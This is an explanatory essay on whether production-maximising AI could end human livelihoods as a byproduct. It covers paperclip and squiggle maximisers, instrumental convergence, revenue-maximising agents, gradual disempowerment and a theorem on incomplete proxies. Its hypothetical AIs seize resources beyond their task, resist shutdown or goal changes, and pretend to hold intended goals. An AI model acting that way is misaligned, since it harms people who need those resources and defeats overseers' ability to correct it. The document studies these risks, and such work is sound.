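# AI systems that maximise production: whether they would end human livelihoods, and the argument from catastrophic side effects

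## The argument and the terms it uses

The byproduct argument holds that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a whole economy of such systems, could cause a catastrophe just by pursuing a large output of some product. The question is whether machines set to produce as much as possible could take away people's incomes, and eventually the food, water and land that keep people alive, without anyone having wanted that. The argument does not depend on machines becoming conscious or hostile.

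This kind of harm is common in ordinary life. In 1965 the city of Liverpool opened a reservoir in the Tryweryn valley in Wales that flooded the village of Capel Celyn, with its school, chapel, post office and twelve farms. The council wanted drinking water and had nothing against the villagers, who happened to live where the reservoir was to go. According to the BBC's *The thriving village flooded to make water for Liverpool*, more than 70 people had to leave their homes against their will, despite nearly a decade of protest and overwhelming opposition from Welsh members of parliament. The council apologised forty years after the opening. This was a small case of its kind. The World Commission on Dams estimated in 2000 that dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people, as quoted in the World Rainforest Movement's *The World Commission on Dams report*.

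A side effect can be foreseen. Everyone at Tryweryn knew in advance that the reservoir would flood the villagers' homes. But the villagers survived and found other homes, and Liverpool needed only a limited amount of water, whereas the byproduct argument concerns systems for which no amount of production is enough.

### Goals, maximisers and alignment

A production goal is a goal to make output, revenue or profit as large as possible. An example is "Make as many bottles as possible." "Supply the city with enough water" is not a production goal, because a big enough reservoir satisfies it.

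A maximiser is a system that always picks the available action a with the highest expected value of G, the quantity in its goal. This expected value is written E[G | a]. If G is the number of bottles produced, a maximiser will pick an action expected to add one bottle over an action expected to add none, however many bottles it has already produced. Effects that do not change G, now or later, do not affect its choice.

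Few things behave quite like a maximiser. "Goal-directed" is a looser and more useful term for anything that tends to bring about a certain outcome across varied circumstances. Things can be goal-directed to different degrees. A sales team that finds new customers when old ones leave is goal-directed, even though it stops work in the evening, while a maximiser is the extreme case. Neither term implies an inner life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point and also cautions that a system trained with rewards for some result does not necessarily maximise that reward once it is in use. This caution applies to everything below.

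A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues only because it helps with something else. For a bottle factory, for example, electricity is instrumental. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that instrumental value always depends on the situation, so continued operation has no instrumental value for a system that has finished its task, or whose work another system can take over at no loss.

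A system is aligned when it pursues what the people it serves want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word both to single AI systems and to whole societal systems such as an economy or a state. An economy can be misaligned even if every AI system in it is aligned, because each firm's AI might do exactly what the firm's owner asks while the economy as a whole serves most people badly. Here, "aligned" on its own refers to a single AI system. A livelihood is a person's means of living, whether from wages, property or public payments.

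### Harm as an aim, a means or a byproduct

Someone who burns down a rival's shop out of spite aims to do harm. Someone who burns it down to win the rival's customers uses harm as a means. If the fire spreads from a bonfire that had nothing to do with the rival, the harm is a byproduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the difference between a means and a side effect with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks military targets, knowing that the same number of civilians will die. The two can be told apart by asking what would have happened if the civilians had survived. The terror bomber's plan would have failed, while the tactical bomber's would have worked just as well. By the same test, the harm to the villagers of Capel Celyn was a byproduct, since Liverpool would still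 have had its water if they had all moved away years before.

Philosophers use this distinction to judge what a person may do. They require the harm to be in proportion to the good, and on Michael Walzer's widely cited view, a person who foresees a side effect must also accept some risk or give up some benefit to keep it small. A maximiser with a production goal would not do this, because every bottle it gave up would lower its score. In the byproduct argument, the distinction is used to predict harm rather than to assign blame, and it implies that an engineer or regulator who looked for malicious intent would find none.

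A story about AI can include both deaths that are side effects and deaths that are a means to an end. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined routes to human extinction by whether anyone intends to kill, and offers one story in which nobody does. Robots become the world's main producers and consumers, solar panels earn more than crops on the same land, farming dwindles and most people starve. Those deaths are a byproduct, but when some people revolt, machines kill them off as pests, and these deaths are a means of keeping the land. The story still counts as unintended extinction because most people die of hunger. In general, though, an argument that starts from indifference can become one about conflict once people try to defend themselves.

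### Four outcomes

Discussions of the subject often run four outcomes together.

- Lost jobs: machines do the work that people used to do for pay.
- Lost livelihoods: people have no adequate income from any source, including property and public payments.
- Lost influence: people can no longer steer the economy, the culture or the state, however well they live.
- Extinction: no human beings remain.

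One of these does not necessarily lead to the next. A pensioner, for example, has no job but has a secure livelihood. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future they call relative disempowerment, in which the share of national income that goes to wages falls towards zero. People live comfortably on investments, redistribution or a basic income, but lose their say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

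Lost influence is the vaguest of the four. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that most writing on the subject means losing control of an AI system, whereas people care about being able to choose and reach their goals, such as a reliable supply of food. The two losses can occur separately. They also summarise three mechanisms of disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people; in incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things; in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Incapacitation fits the byproduct argument most closely because it can happen without anyone giving orders.

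The claim that humans would go extinct needs a separate argument. People live in dispersed places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecks the world economy would still need, as Sienicki and Sienicki put it, an additional mechanism to eliminate all the survivors. Kulveit and colleagues argue briefly, and only, that extinction could plausibly follow if people lost their influence. The loss would be global and permanent, and people without influence could not secure the substantial resources that human flourishing requires. It would take several further arguments to get from evidence that AI is replacing office workers to a conclusion about human survival.

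### The premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The goal leaves out things that people need.
2. A capable system pursuing the goal has reason to take resources and to resist attempts to change it or switch it off.
3. People lose the income or the power with which they could bid for what they need.
4. Production on that scale damages what people need to live.
5. People build such systems.
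6. Nobody stops the systems in time.

The conclusion is that people lose their livelihoods, and possibly their lives, although nobody aimed at either. "Has reason" in premise 2 means only that taking resources and avoiding shutdown would raise the system's score on its goal. The claim that very different final goals all favour these instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence.

Premises 1 to 4 describe what would happen if such systems ran unchecked, and premises 5 and 6 state that they will run unchecked. The two most common replies to the argument, that nobody would build such a system and that people would shut it down, deny premises 5 and 6. Premise 3 is enough to threaten livelihoods and influence, but the threat to life through ruined land, water or air depends on premise 4.

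Because the conclusion depends on all the premises being true together, moderate doubts about each one add up. A reader who gave each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones were true, would arrive at about 26 per cent for all of them together. This figure only illustrates the arithmetic, and it could mislead in either direction because the premises can come true by more than one route.

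### One powerful system or many competing firms

In one version of the argument, a single AI system becomes so capable that nothing can rival it. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave this version on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025: if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This version depends almost entirely on premise 2. The system must be close enough to a maximiser that more resources are always worth having, and capable enough to take them. Premise 3 reduces to the claim that people lose power, because a system that can seize farmland has no need to outbid the farmers. Premise 5 requires somebody to build such a system, though one system may be enough. Premise 6 depends on whether the system can defeat the people trying to stop it.

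The other version has many automated firms and no dominant one. Here the omission in premise 1 lies in the market more than in any machine's instructions, because firms make what customers pay for, and a hungry person without money adds nothing to demand. Competition takes the place of premise 2. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI, and the same pressure would act on a firm that passed up cheap land or energy. Even if every AI system had modest aims, was obedient and was aligned with its owner, the economy could still expand as if something were maximising output, because firms that held back would lose their business to the rest.

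The many-firms version doesn't need a maximiser, but it depends much more on premise 3. As long as people have enough income from shares or public payments, somebody can make money by growing food for them, and the argument falls well short of establishing extinction. Premise 5 becomes easier to accept, since an automated economy could arise from thousands of ordinary purchases whose combined effect nobody tracks. For premise 6, the obstacle is political. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

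The difference affects which remedies would work. A reliable method of aligning single systems would greatly reduce the danger from one powerful system, but Kulveit and colleagues hold that it would not be sufficient against the gradual kind. A guaranteed income would help people considerably in an economy where competing firms still had to buy what they used, but it would not protect them from a system that takes resources without paying.

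### Wiener and Bostrom

The mathematician Norbert Wiener set out part of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. He began with checkers programs that learned from play and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the people who had programmed them. He argued that such machines work faster than people can follow, so their makers may not know when to switch them off until it is too late. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". This gives premise 1 and a reason to believe premise 6, but not premise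 2, because the factory seizes nothing and does not resist, and the person it ruins is its owner. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, Wiener had separately warned of an abrupt and final end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour.

The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which considers a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Unlike Wiener's factory, the first such system might well be unrivalled and able to thwart any attempt to block its top goal, even if that goal were only to make paperclips and resulted from a well-meaning team's mistake. It would also have a reason to keep the goal. A rational system whose top goal is X will not switch to Y if it foresees that switching would make X less likely.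 Bostrom limited this reasoning to systems with one clearly identified top goal, and allowed that human beings may not have one. He still recommended giving a superintelligence such a goal, because a friendly goal would be as hard to change as a harmful one. The paper does not consider competing firms, which became central to the discussion only much later, notably in Andrew Critch's 2021 story of a "production web" of automated companies.

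## The examples used to illustrate the argument

### Paperclips

Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions paperclips twice, for different purposes. The first mention is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, one of which is that its motives need not resemble human ones. Bostrom sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt. It seems just as possible to him that one could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. This example illustrates what Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence.

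The second mention comes in a discussion of how creating a superintelligence could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and builds a machine whose top goal is making paperclips. The machine turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom covers this in two sentences without describing what happens to people, and leaves readers to work out that nobody could live on a planet of paperclip factories.

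The story illustrates premise 1 because a goal that counts only paperclips gives no weight to food or air. It illustrates premise 2 because the machine takes everything it can use and resists any change to its goal. Bostrom argues briefly for the machine's power. He expects a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear state. He does not argue that a design mistake would produce a maximiser with one clean goal, or that the team would fail to notice the mistake while the machine was still weak.

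LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki article from an online forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the early steps. A system with roughly human abilities might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start making them. It would also improve its own intelligence in order to make more paperclips. These steps need not look alarming at first. The catastrophe comes after self-improvement has made the system far more capable than humans, which the article assumes would happen. The article adds that a less capable system might take over a society that had already automated most of its work.

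The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives a more exact definition. The quantity to be maximised is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip i lasts tᵢ seconds, the total is

U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

One paperclip that lasts a century therefore counts as much as a hundred that last a year each. A system with this goal would have paperclips to protect even after it ran out of metal, so its work would never end. The goal of maximising a factory's output is slightly different, because it counts each paperclip as it leaves the line and gives the system no reason to guard it afterwards. Yudkowsky's definition only requires the system to prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips, so the system does not need perfect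 foresight.

The example deliberately uses a dull goal. According to LessWrong, paperclips suit it because nobody is likely to build such a system and because the goal seems to pose little danger and carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If the machine's goal were to win wars, readers would blame the goal for the deaths. If it were to cure cancer, many would sympathise with the machine, even though it could eliminate cancer by killing every human being. Making paperclips is neither wicked nor noble, so readers can see that the harm comes from leaving everything else out of the goal.

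LessWrong responds to the common objection that no intelligent machine would do anything so stupid. It argues that this would be stupid for humans, who care about life, love and variety, but not for a system that cared only about paperclips, which would keep its goal for the reason Bostrom gave. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence must bring sensible goals, but it doesn't address how often a real process of building AI would produce such a single-minded goal.

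Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this makes people's deaths a means of getting raw material. But a human body contains only about four grams of iron, enough for a handful of small paperclips, and the world's steelworks take roughly ten minutes to produce as much iron as all living people contain. The threat in the example comes almost entirely from the factories using the land, energy and air that people need. The factories would use these even if the people had already gone, so the deaths are a byproduct.

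### Was it ever about a factory?

In Bostrom's paper, programmers trying to build a superintelligence that is good for the world mistakenly build one that makes paperclips. Many people take the example as a forecast about industry, in which a paperclip company tells a very capable AI to make paperclips and gets far too many, but the paper contains no such company.

Yudkowsky has objected to the factory reading more strongly. According to a later version of the LessWrong article, he has said that the intended lesson was a failure of inner alignment. In an outer alignment failure, people give a system the wrong goal, whereas in an inner alignment failure the goal they intend may be sensible, but the system's internal processes settle on a different one that looks arbitrary to a human. In this version of the example, nobody asks for paperclips, but the machine ends up valuing a tiny molecular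 shape, which might happen to look like a paperclip, because that shape scores best on whatever criterion training left behind. LessWrong therefore renamed the example the "squiggle maximizer".

The early texts only partly support this account. Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list in March 2003 about machines devoted to endless paperclips, but the passage people usually cite is about why that goal seems stupid to us, which he attributes to our human morals. Bostrom's paper attributes the outcome to an error in designing the goal system, which in 2003 would have suggested a programmer's mistake more than an unexpected result of training. The example seems to have meant slightly different things to different people from the start.

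The choice of reading affects the argument a good deal. If the danger lies in a foolish instruction, people can avoid it by giving better instructions, and a natural reply is that nobody would ask for unlimited paperclips. This reply fails against the squiggle version, because premise 5 no longer requires anyone to want the outcome. However, the squiggle version needs evidence that training tends to produce systems that pursue strange goals single-mindedly, and it has little to do with production as such. The factory reading may distort what Yudkowsky meant, but its argument about production goals is older than the paperclip example, since Wiener made it in 1960 using bottles.

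### The mathematics problem

Another example gives the AI a task that has an end, which is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook credits the example to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He is supposed to have suggested that a program designed to solve the hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The attribution is not firm. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him, in slightly different words. The idea would fit his published views, though. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that the more freedom people give their servants to choose methods, the more they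 expose themselves to accidents.

The earliest detailed discussion here is Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), in which a machine turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and exterminates humanity in the process.

The example adds to the paperclip story because a limited task does not necessarily limit the resources that a system would use for it. Suppose that G is 1 if the system finds a proof and 0 if it does not. The expected value of G is then simply the probability of finding one:

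E[G | a] = P(proof | a)

If existing computers give a 99 per cent chance of success, and computers made out of the whole planet would give 99.9 per cent, a maximiser converts the planet. Yudkowsky likewise argues that the gain from converting the solar system may be extremely small, but that the conversion is still worthwhile to a system whose goal attaches no value to how things are now. The deaths are again a byproduct, but of the method rather than the product, since the proof itself would harm nobody.

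The finite task is safer in one respect. Yudkowsky points out that once a system has achieved a goal that no later event can undo, such as proving a theorem, its continued existence does nothing more for that goal, so it would have no reason to defend itself afterwards. This would help little if the system had already destroyed the planet while completing the task.

The example mainly illustrates premise 2. It assumes that the system has no other goals, that its objective doesn't penalise using resources, and that it has the industrial means to rebuild a planet. It also assumes that the obstacle to solving the problem is a lack of computing power, when it might be a missing idea.

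In 2001 Yudkowsky thought the catastrophe was unlikely, but he described two ways it could happen. First, a system that cared about people might fail to notice that converting the solar system would hurt them. But even a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan would affect could prompt it to think harder. A system clever enough to carry out the plan should also be clever enough to see the problem, and researchers would meet many smaller mistakes like this in the laboratory first. Second, programmers could make the proof the system's only final goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". Programmers value a proof because somebody wants to read it, and nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people. A machine given the proof as a final goal would lose that context. This second case depends on programmers being able to choose a system's final goal, which they cannot do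 in the squiggle version of the paperclip story.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The example used this problem to stand for an almost impossible task, but solving it did not take a planet's worth of computers. This counts against one assumption in the example but does much less to test premise 2, because Claude was working with a mathematician and there is no sign that it was built to care only about finding a proof.

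### Company revenue

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the standard argument for catastrophe before criticising it. One step in that argument is that goals which are both disastrous and temporarily useful are easy to find. Her example is an advanced AI whose sole objective is to "maximize company revenue". Unlike unlimited paperclips, more revenue is something nearly every company would like. The AI might make money for the company for a time, then pursue the same goal in ways that blatantly harm society once it has enough influence and resources.

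The revenue maximiser is the most realistic of the examples with a single system, mostly because of premise 5. A board of directors could order one on purpose and be pleased with it for years, whereas a paperclip maximiser would need a strange accident to exist. Revenue is also easy to measure, so a company can reward a system for raising it. In the early stages, the behaviour that premise 2 describes would look like good management. A company expects a successful manager to acquire capital, suppliers and political contacts, so it would have trouble telling when the system was using these only to raise revenue and no longer to benefit the company.

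The timing also makes premise 6 more plausible, because the benefits arrive first and go to the people best placed to switch the system off. By the time the harm is obvious, those people have profits to protect and the system has more means to resist. Grace's sentence leaves out how the system gets from one stage to the other, and a regulator or a rival might well notice something wrong in between.

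It matters whether the goal is revenue or profit. Revenue is the money that comes in before costs, so an AI that maximised only revenue would sell ten-pound notes for nine pounds each and ruin its owner, much as Wiener's bottle factory would. Profit is a less foolish goal, but neither includes the harm that a company does to people who are not its customers, unless the law makes the company pay for it.

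Revenue also differs from paperclips because it requires paying customers. A system that made all its customers destitute would lose their business, so it has some reason to keep people solvent. But the customers need not be human, which weakens that reason. Two automated companies can raise each other's revenue by selling the same goods back and forth, and companies in a machine economy such as Critch's production web could do so by trading real steel and electricity. The example therefore supports a claim about lost livelihoods better than one about extinction, which would require further assumptions about land, food and power.

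Its largest assumption is that revenue is the system's "sole" goal. Companies give managers many instructions, including to obey the law, and a system that raises revenue need not put revenue above everything else. Grace herself describes a milder possibility, in which an AI tries to make Walmart as profitable as it can by planning and forecasting, and rarely does anything shocking.

### Autofac and Universal Paperclips

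In Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" (1955), people set up a network of automatic factories during a devastating war to make and deliver what the population needs. None of the machines is superintelligent, but after the war they go on mining, manufacturing and delivering, using up the resources the survivors hope to use to rebuild their own industry. When the survivors smash a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. They then complain that the milk is "pizzled", a meaningless word, and the factory sends a machine to investigate. The machine can take complaints about the product, but the survivors cannot get it to consider shutting down the factories.

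In the end the human survivors lay out scarce tungsten as bait to make neighbouring factories fight over it. The factories wreck one another, but the survivors lose their deliveries and end up poorer than before. Part of a factory is still running underground, shooting out metal seeds that grow into new factories.

"Autofac" illustrates premises 4 and 6. Unusually, its factories provide for people quite well. Until the fighting starts, the survivors have a livelihood of a sort but have lost influence over production. They then give up much of that livelihood trying to regain influence. Dick simply assumes that the factories can repair and supply themselves, and that their builders left no working way to turn them off. The earlier war has also removed the governments and armies that might have dealt with the problem.

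In *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, the player plays the paperclip-making AI. The player starts by making paperclips one click at a time, setting their price, and buying wire and machines. As the AI succeeds, its human owners give it more "trust", which the player spends on processors and memory. It can also earn trust by doing people favours, such as curing cancer. Eventually the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, and people become irrelevant. The AI turns the Earth into paperclips, sends self-copying probes into space, and finishes when it has used up all the matter in the universe.

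The game illustrates premise 2 better than a written description can, because players take each step simply to make the number go up. It also shows the difference between revenue and output. While the AI has to sell its paperclips, weak demand holds it back and it has to please its customers. After the drones are released, the money disappears from the screen and production speeds up enormously, because selling was only an instrumental goal. But Lantz wrote the rules so that the favours earn trust and the drones always work, so winning the game doesn't show whether real people would hand over trust so easily.

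### Possible and likely

A thought experiment can show that an outcome is consistent with a set of premises, and one coherent case is enough to refute a claim that something can never happen. The paperclip story refutes the claim that great intelligence guarantees decent goals, and the mathematics problem refutes the claim that a task with an end is always safe. But these examples show only that the outcomes are logically possible. A story about rebuilding the solar system can be free of contradiction even if no machine could do it.

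Stories of this kind cannot show that their outcomes are likely, because each author assumes the points that people dispute most, usually that the system has only one goal and that nobody stops it in time. Collecting more stories does not help, because their authors also chose the endings.

The absurdity of a paperclip catastrophe is not enough reason to dismiss the argument. Every added detail makes a story less probable, and the probability that a machine will destroy the world for paperclips in particular is close to zero. But the general claim covers every goal that leaves out what people need, so it could be much more probable than any one example, just as somebody usually wins a lottery in which each ticket is almost certain to lose. How much more probable depends on what goals training produces, what companies would choose to build, and how people would respond when a system began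 to go wrong.

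## Why maximising an incomplete goal damages what the goal leaves out

Leaving things people need out of the goal (premise 1) does harm mainly if the system changes those things. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

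The word "often" matters because the system has a reason to change a variable its goal leaves out only if doing so helps with a variable the goal includes. A driverless car whose only goal was to reach the airport quickly would drive at top speed, because respecting speed limits and the passengers' comfort would slow it down. It would leave the radio alone, because the radio doesn't affect the travel time.

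### Dividing the water

Suppose that a planner has 100 units of water a day to divide between a factory and some farms. The factory makes one crate of bottles from each unit. The farms must get 30 units or people go hungry, but the planner's goal counts only crates. If x is the factory's share and y is the farms', the problem is:

maximise x, subject to x + y ≤ 100, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The planner gives all 100 units to the factory and none to the farms (x = 100, y = 0), because each unit moved from the farms to the factory adds a crate.

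Adding a minimum for the farms, y ≥ 30, fixes this. The answer becomes x = 70 and y = 30, and people can eat. But the planner gives the farms exactly 30 units, so people still go hungry if the farms actually need 33. The wording of the minimum also matters, because if it requires only that 30 units reach the farms, the planner could run all 100 units through the factory and send the farms 30 units of poisonous waste water.

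The same problem recurs with the next omitted need. Suppose the factory's smoke makes the air dangerous unless 10 units a day go to scrubbers, which spray water through the exhaust to catch the soot. The planner gives the scrubbers nothing until somebody adds a second minimum, which makes the split 60, 30 and 10. The next omitted need might be that of the fish in the river. Something similar happened with refrigerants. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

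Leaving something out of the goal does less damage in some circumstances. If the factory can use only 60 units, the planner gains nothing by keeping the other 40 from the farms. And if the factory needs workers, hungry workers will make fewer bottles, so the planner will water the farms even though its goal doesn't include food, but only enough to feed the workers. Production goals protect people today partly through this need for workers, and automation would weaken that protection.

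### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. They describe the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, such as food and clean air. People's utility U(s), a measure of how good the state s is for them, rises with every attribute. C(s) also rises with every attribute, so the limit C(s) ≤ 0 stops all the attributes from rising together. Each attribute has a minimum, bᵢ. A robot optimises a proxy for U that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. It changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

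Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. If the system maximises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the other two, which gives a utility of about 14. As the system moves towards that point, utility first rises, then levels off and falls. The loss is limited here because pushing diversity below zero would not free any capacity for revenue.

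Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled. This generalises the water example. They point out that this outcome may not be bad for people, since some attributes are harmless at their minimum.

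The second theorem gives two conditions under which the result must be bad. First, for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its edges. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete proxy eventually takes people's utility below u, whatever level u one picks.

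Compactness guarantees that some state s* has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute of s* slightly and raising a counted one produces a state that scores higher on the proxy than s*, and therefore higher than every state with utility of at least u. Since the robot eventually passes the score of s*, it must end up in a state with utility below u. The first condition is also necessary, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a route along which utility keeps returning to u or higher.

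A small case makes the pattern visible. Let x be output and y be food, both measured from a common zero point, with x + y ≤ 0 and

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y)

Each extra unit of either good helps less than the one before, and each lost unit hurts more. Suppose a robot counts only x and starts at x = −1 and y = 1, where U is about −3.1. At first people benefit, and U rises to −2 when both goods are at zero. By x = 1, U is back to about −3.1. It then falls to about −20 at x = 3 and about −148 at x = 5, even though the robot's score rises steadily throughout.

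In this small case food can fall without limit, but real food supplies cannot fall below zero. The second condition therefore concerns how bad things are when an omitted attribute reaches its real minimum. People die without food, but are only slightly worse off without ornamental fountains. The theorem supports the byproduct argument only where the goal omits necessities and production uses scarce resources needed to provide them.

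### Limiting impact and updating the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. Then, if the proxy weights the attributes it includes as people do, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. A planner that found 40 units of water on the farms would leave them there and look for better uses of the other 60. But the robot must avoid disturbing many attributes that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

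The other remedy is for a person to check the world at regular intervals, then give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This guarantees nothing without further assumptions, because before the first check the robot could destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. The paper therefore assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up omitted attributes only to gain on counted ones. The person tells it to pursue whatever matters most at the moment relative to the resources it takes, such as food while people are hungry and bottles once they have eaten. For small enough changes, any increase in the proxy then also raises utility. Using both remedies together leads to the best possible state.

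Updating an AI system's goal works only if people can react faster than the world changes and the system doesn't hinder the update, though a capable one might have reason to. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes building the updating into the system. The system would start out uncertain about what people want and learn from their behaviour, so it would generally avoid changing things whose value it did not know.

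*Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats alignment as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has different goals, as an employee may. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) compares a misspecified reward to an incomplete contract. No contract covers every event, because drafters make mistakes, some terms cannot be enforced and drafting for every event would cost too much. Human employees usually fill the gaps with custom and common sense, but a system that maximised only the written terms would not.

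### How prices and laws put omitted costs back

Profit leaves out nearly everything people care about, yet firms have pursued it for centuries without taking all the water, partly because they must pay for what they use. Suppose the water has an owner who sells to the highest bidder. The factory can earn £2 from each unit, while food sells for enough that the farms can bid £10 for each of the first 30 units. The farms get their 30 units even though the factory's goal doesn't include a minimum for them. Prices can protect any need that somebody can pay for, including needs the factory's planner doesn't know about.

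Producers have no financial reason to prevent an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. If a factory makes £100 a day and its smoke causes £150 of illness a day, a filter costing £40 a day would prevent more harm than it costs, but the owner would lose £40 a day by fitting it. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued for correcting such cases with taxes. A tax of £150 a day on the smoke would lead the owner to fit the filter and keep £60 a day.

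Property rights can have the same effect. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owner must compensate them or fit the filter, and the filter is cheaper. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right. If the owner has a right to pollute, the neighbours can offer the owner £60 to fit the filter, and both sides gain. A pollution law can also require the filter.

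Each of these methods can fail. A million neighbours cannot easily bargain together, and people not yet born cannot take part. Governments cannot tax a harm that nobody has discovered, and a fine of £20 a day is cheaper than a £40 filter. In a note to the same paper, Russell reports Danny Hillis's comparison of uncontrollable AI systems with fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. Russell (2022) adds in *If We Succeed* that the market is unlikely to sort good uses of AI from bad ones, partly because of externalities.

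The most serious failure for the byproduct argument can occur without an externality. If the hungry people lose their incomes, as premise 3 supposes, and the farms can bid only £1 a unit, the factory buys all 100 units and pays the full price. Taxes, rights and laws also work only while somebody can enforce them.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the fault lies in the economy's goal. They expect people to train AI to pursue growth if it develops in an economy devoted to endless growth. This doesn't follow for every system, since a firm can train an AI to check invoices without training it to pursue growth. They also suggest capping total resource use, which is more directly relevant here. Capping the factory's water use at 50 units would protect the farms, the scrubbers and the fish without anyone having to list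 them, but it wouldn't prevent harms that don't depend on water, such as noise.

### How close the goal has to be

People's values differ even after careful thought. Grace infers that a range of goals is acceptable, so an AI system whose goals are slightly wrong might be no worse than a stranger. An argument for disaster must therefore show that alignment will be imperfect enough to cause it, and nobody knows how much error that would take.

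The water example shows what this depends on. Suppose the planner counts both the factory and the farms, with diminishing returns to each, but gives the farms a weight w when the correct weight is 1. If it maximises ln x + w ln y, the farms get

y = 100w / (1 + w)

With the correct weight, the farms get 50 units. With half the correct weight they get 33, which is still enough to feed everybody. People go hungry only when w falls below about 0.43, and a planner that omits food feeds nobody. Without diminishing returns, however, a planner that maximises x + wy gives the farms nothing for any w below 1, so undervaluing food by 1 per cent is as bad as leaving it out. Most real production has diminishing returns, which favours Grace's view, but returns might diminish very little for a system that can always build another factory.

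Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the future. A system that ignored boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace answers that this argument is about omitting a component entirely, and that systems trained on a lot of human data seldom make that mistake. Image generators trained on photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, though a child drawing from memory might. If an AI learned human values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than people would. Grace allows that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goal, and whose real goal could be almost anything.

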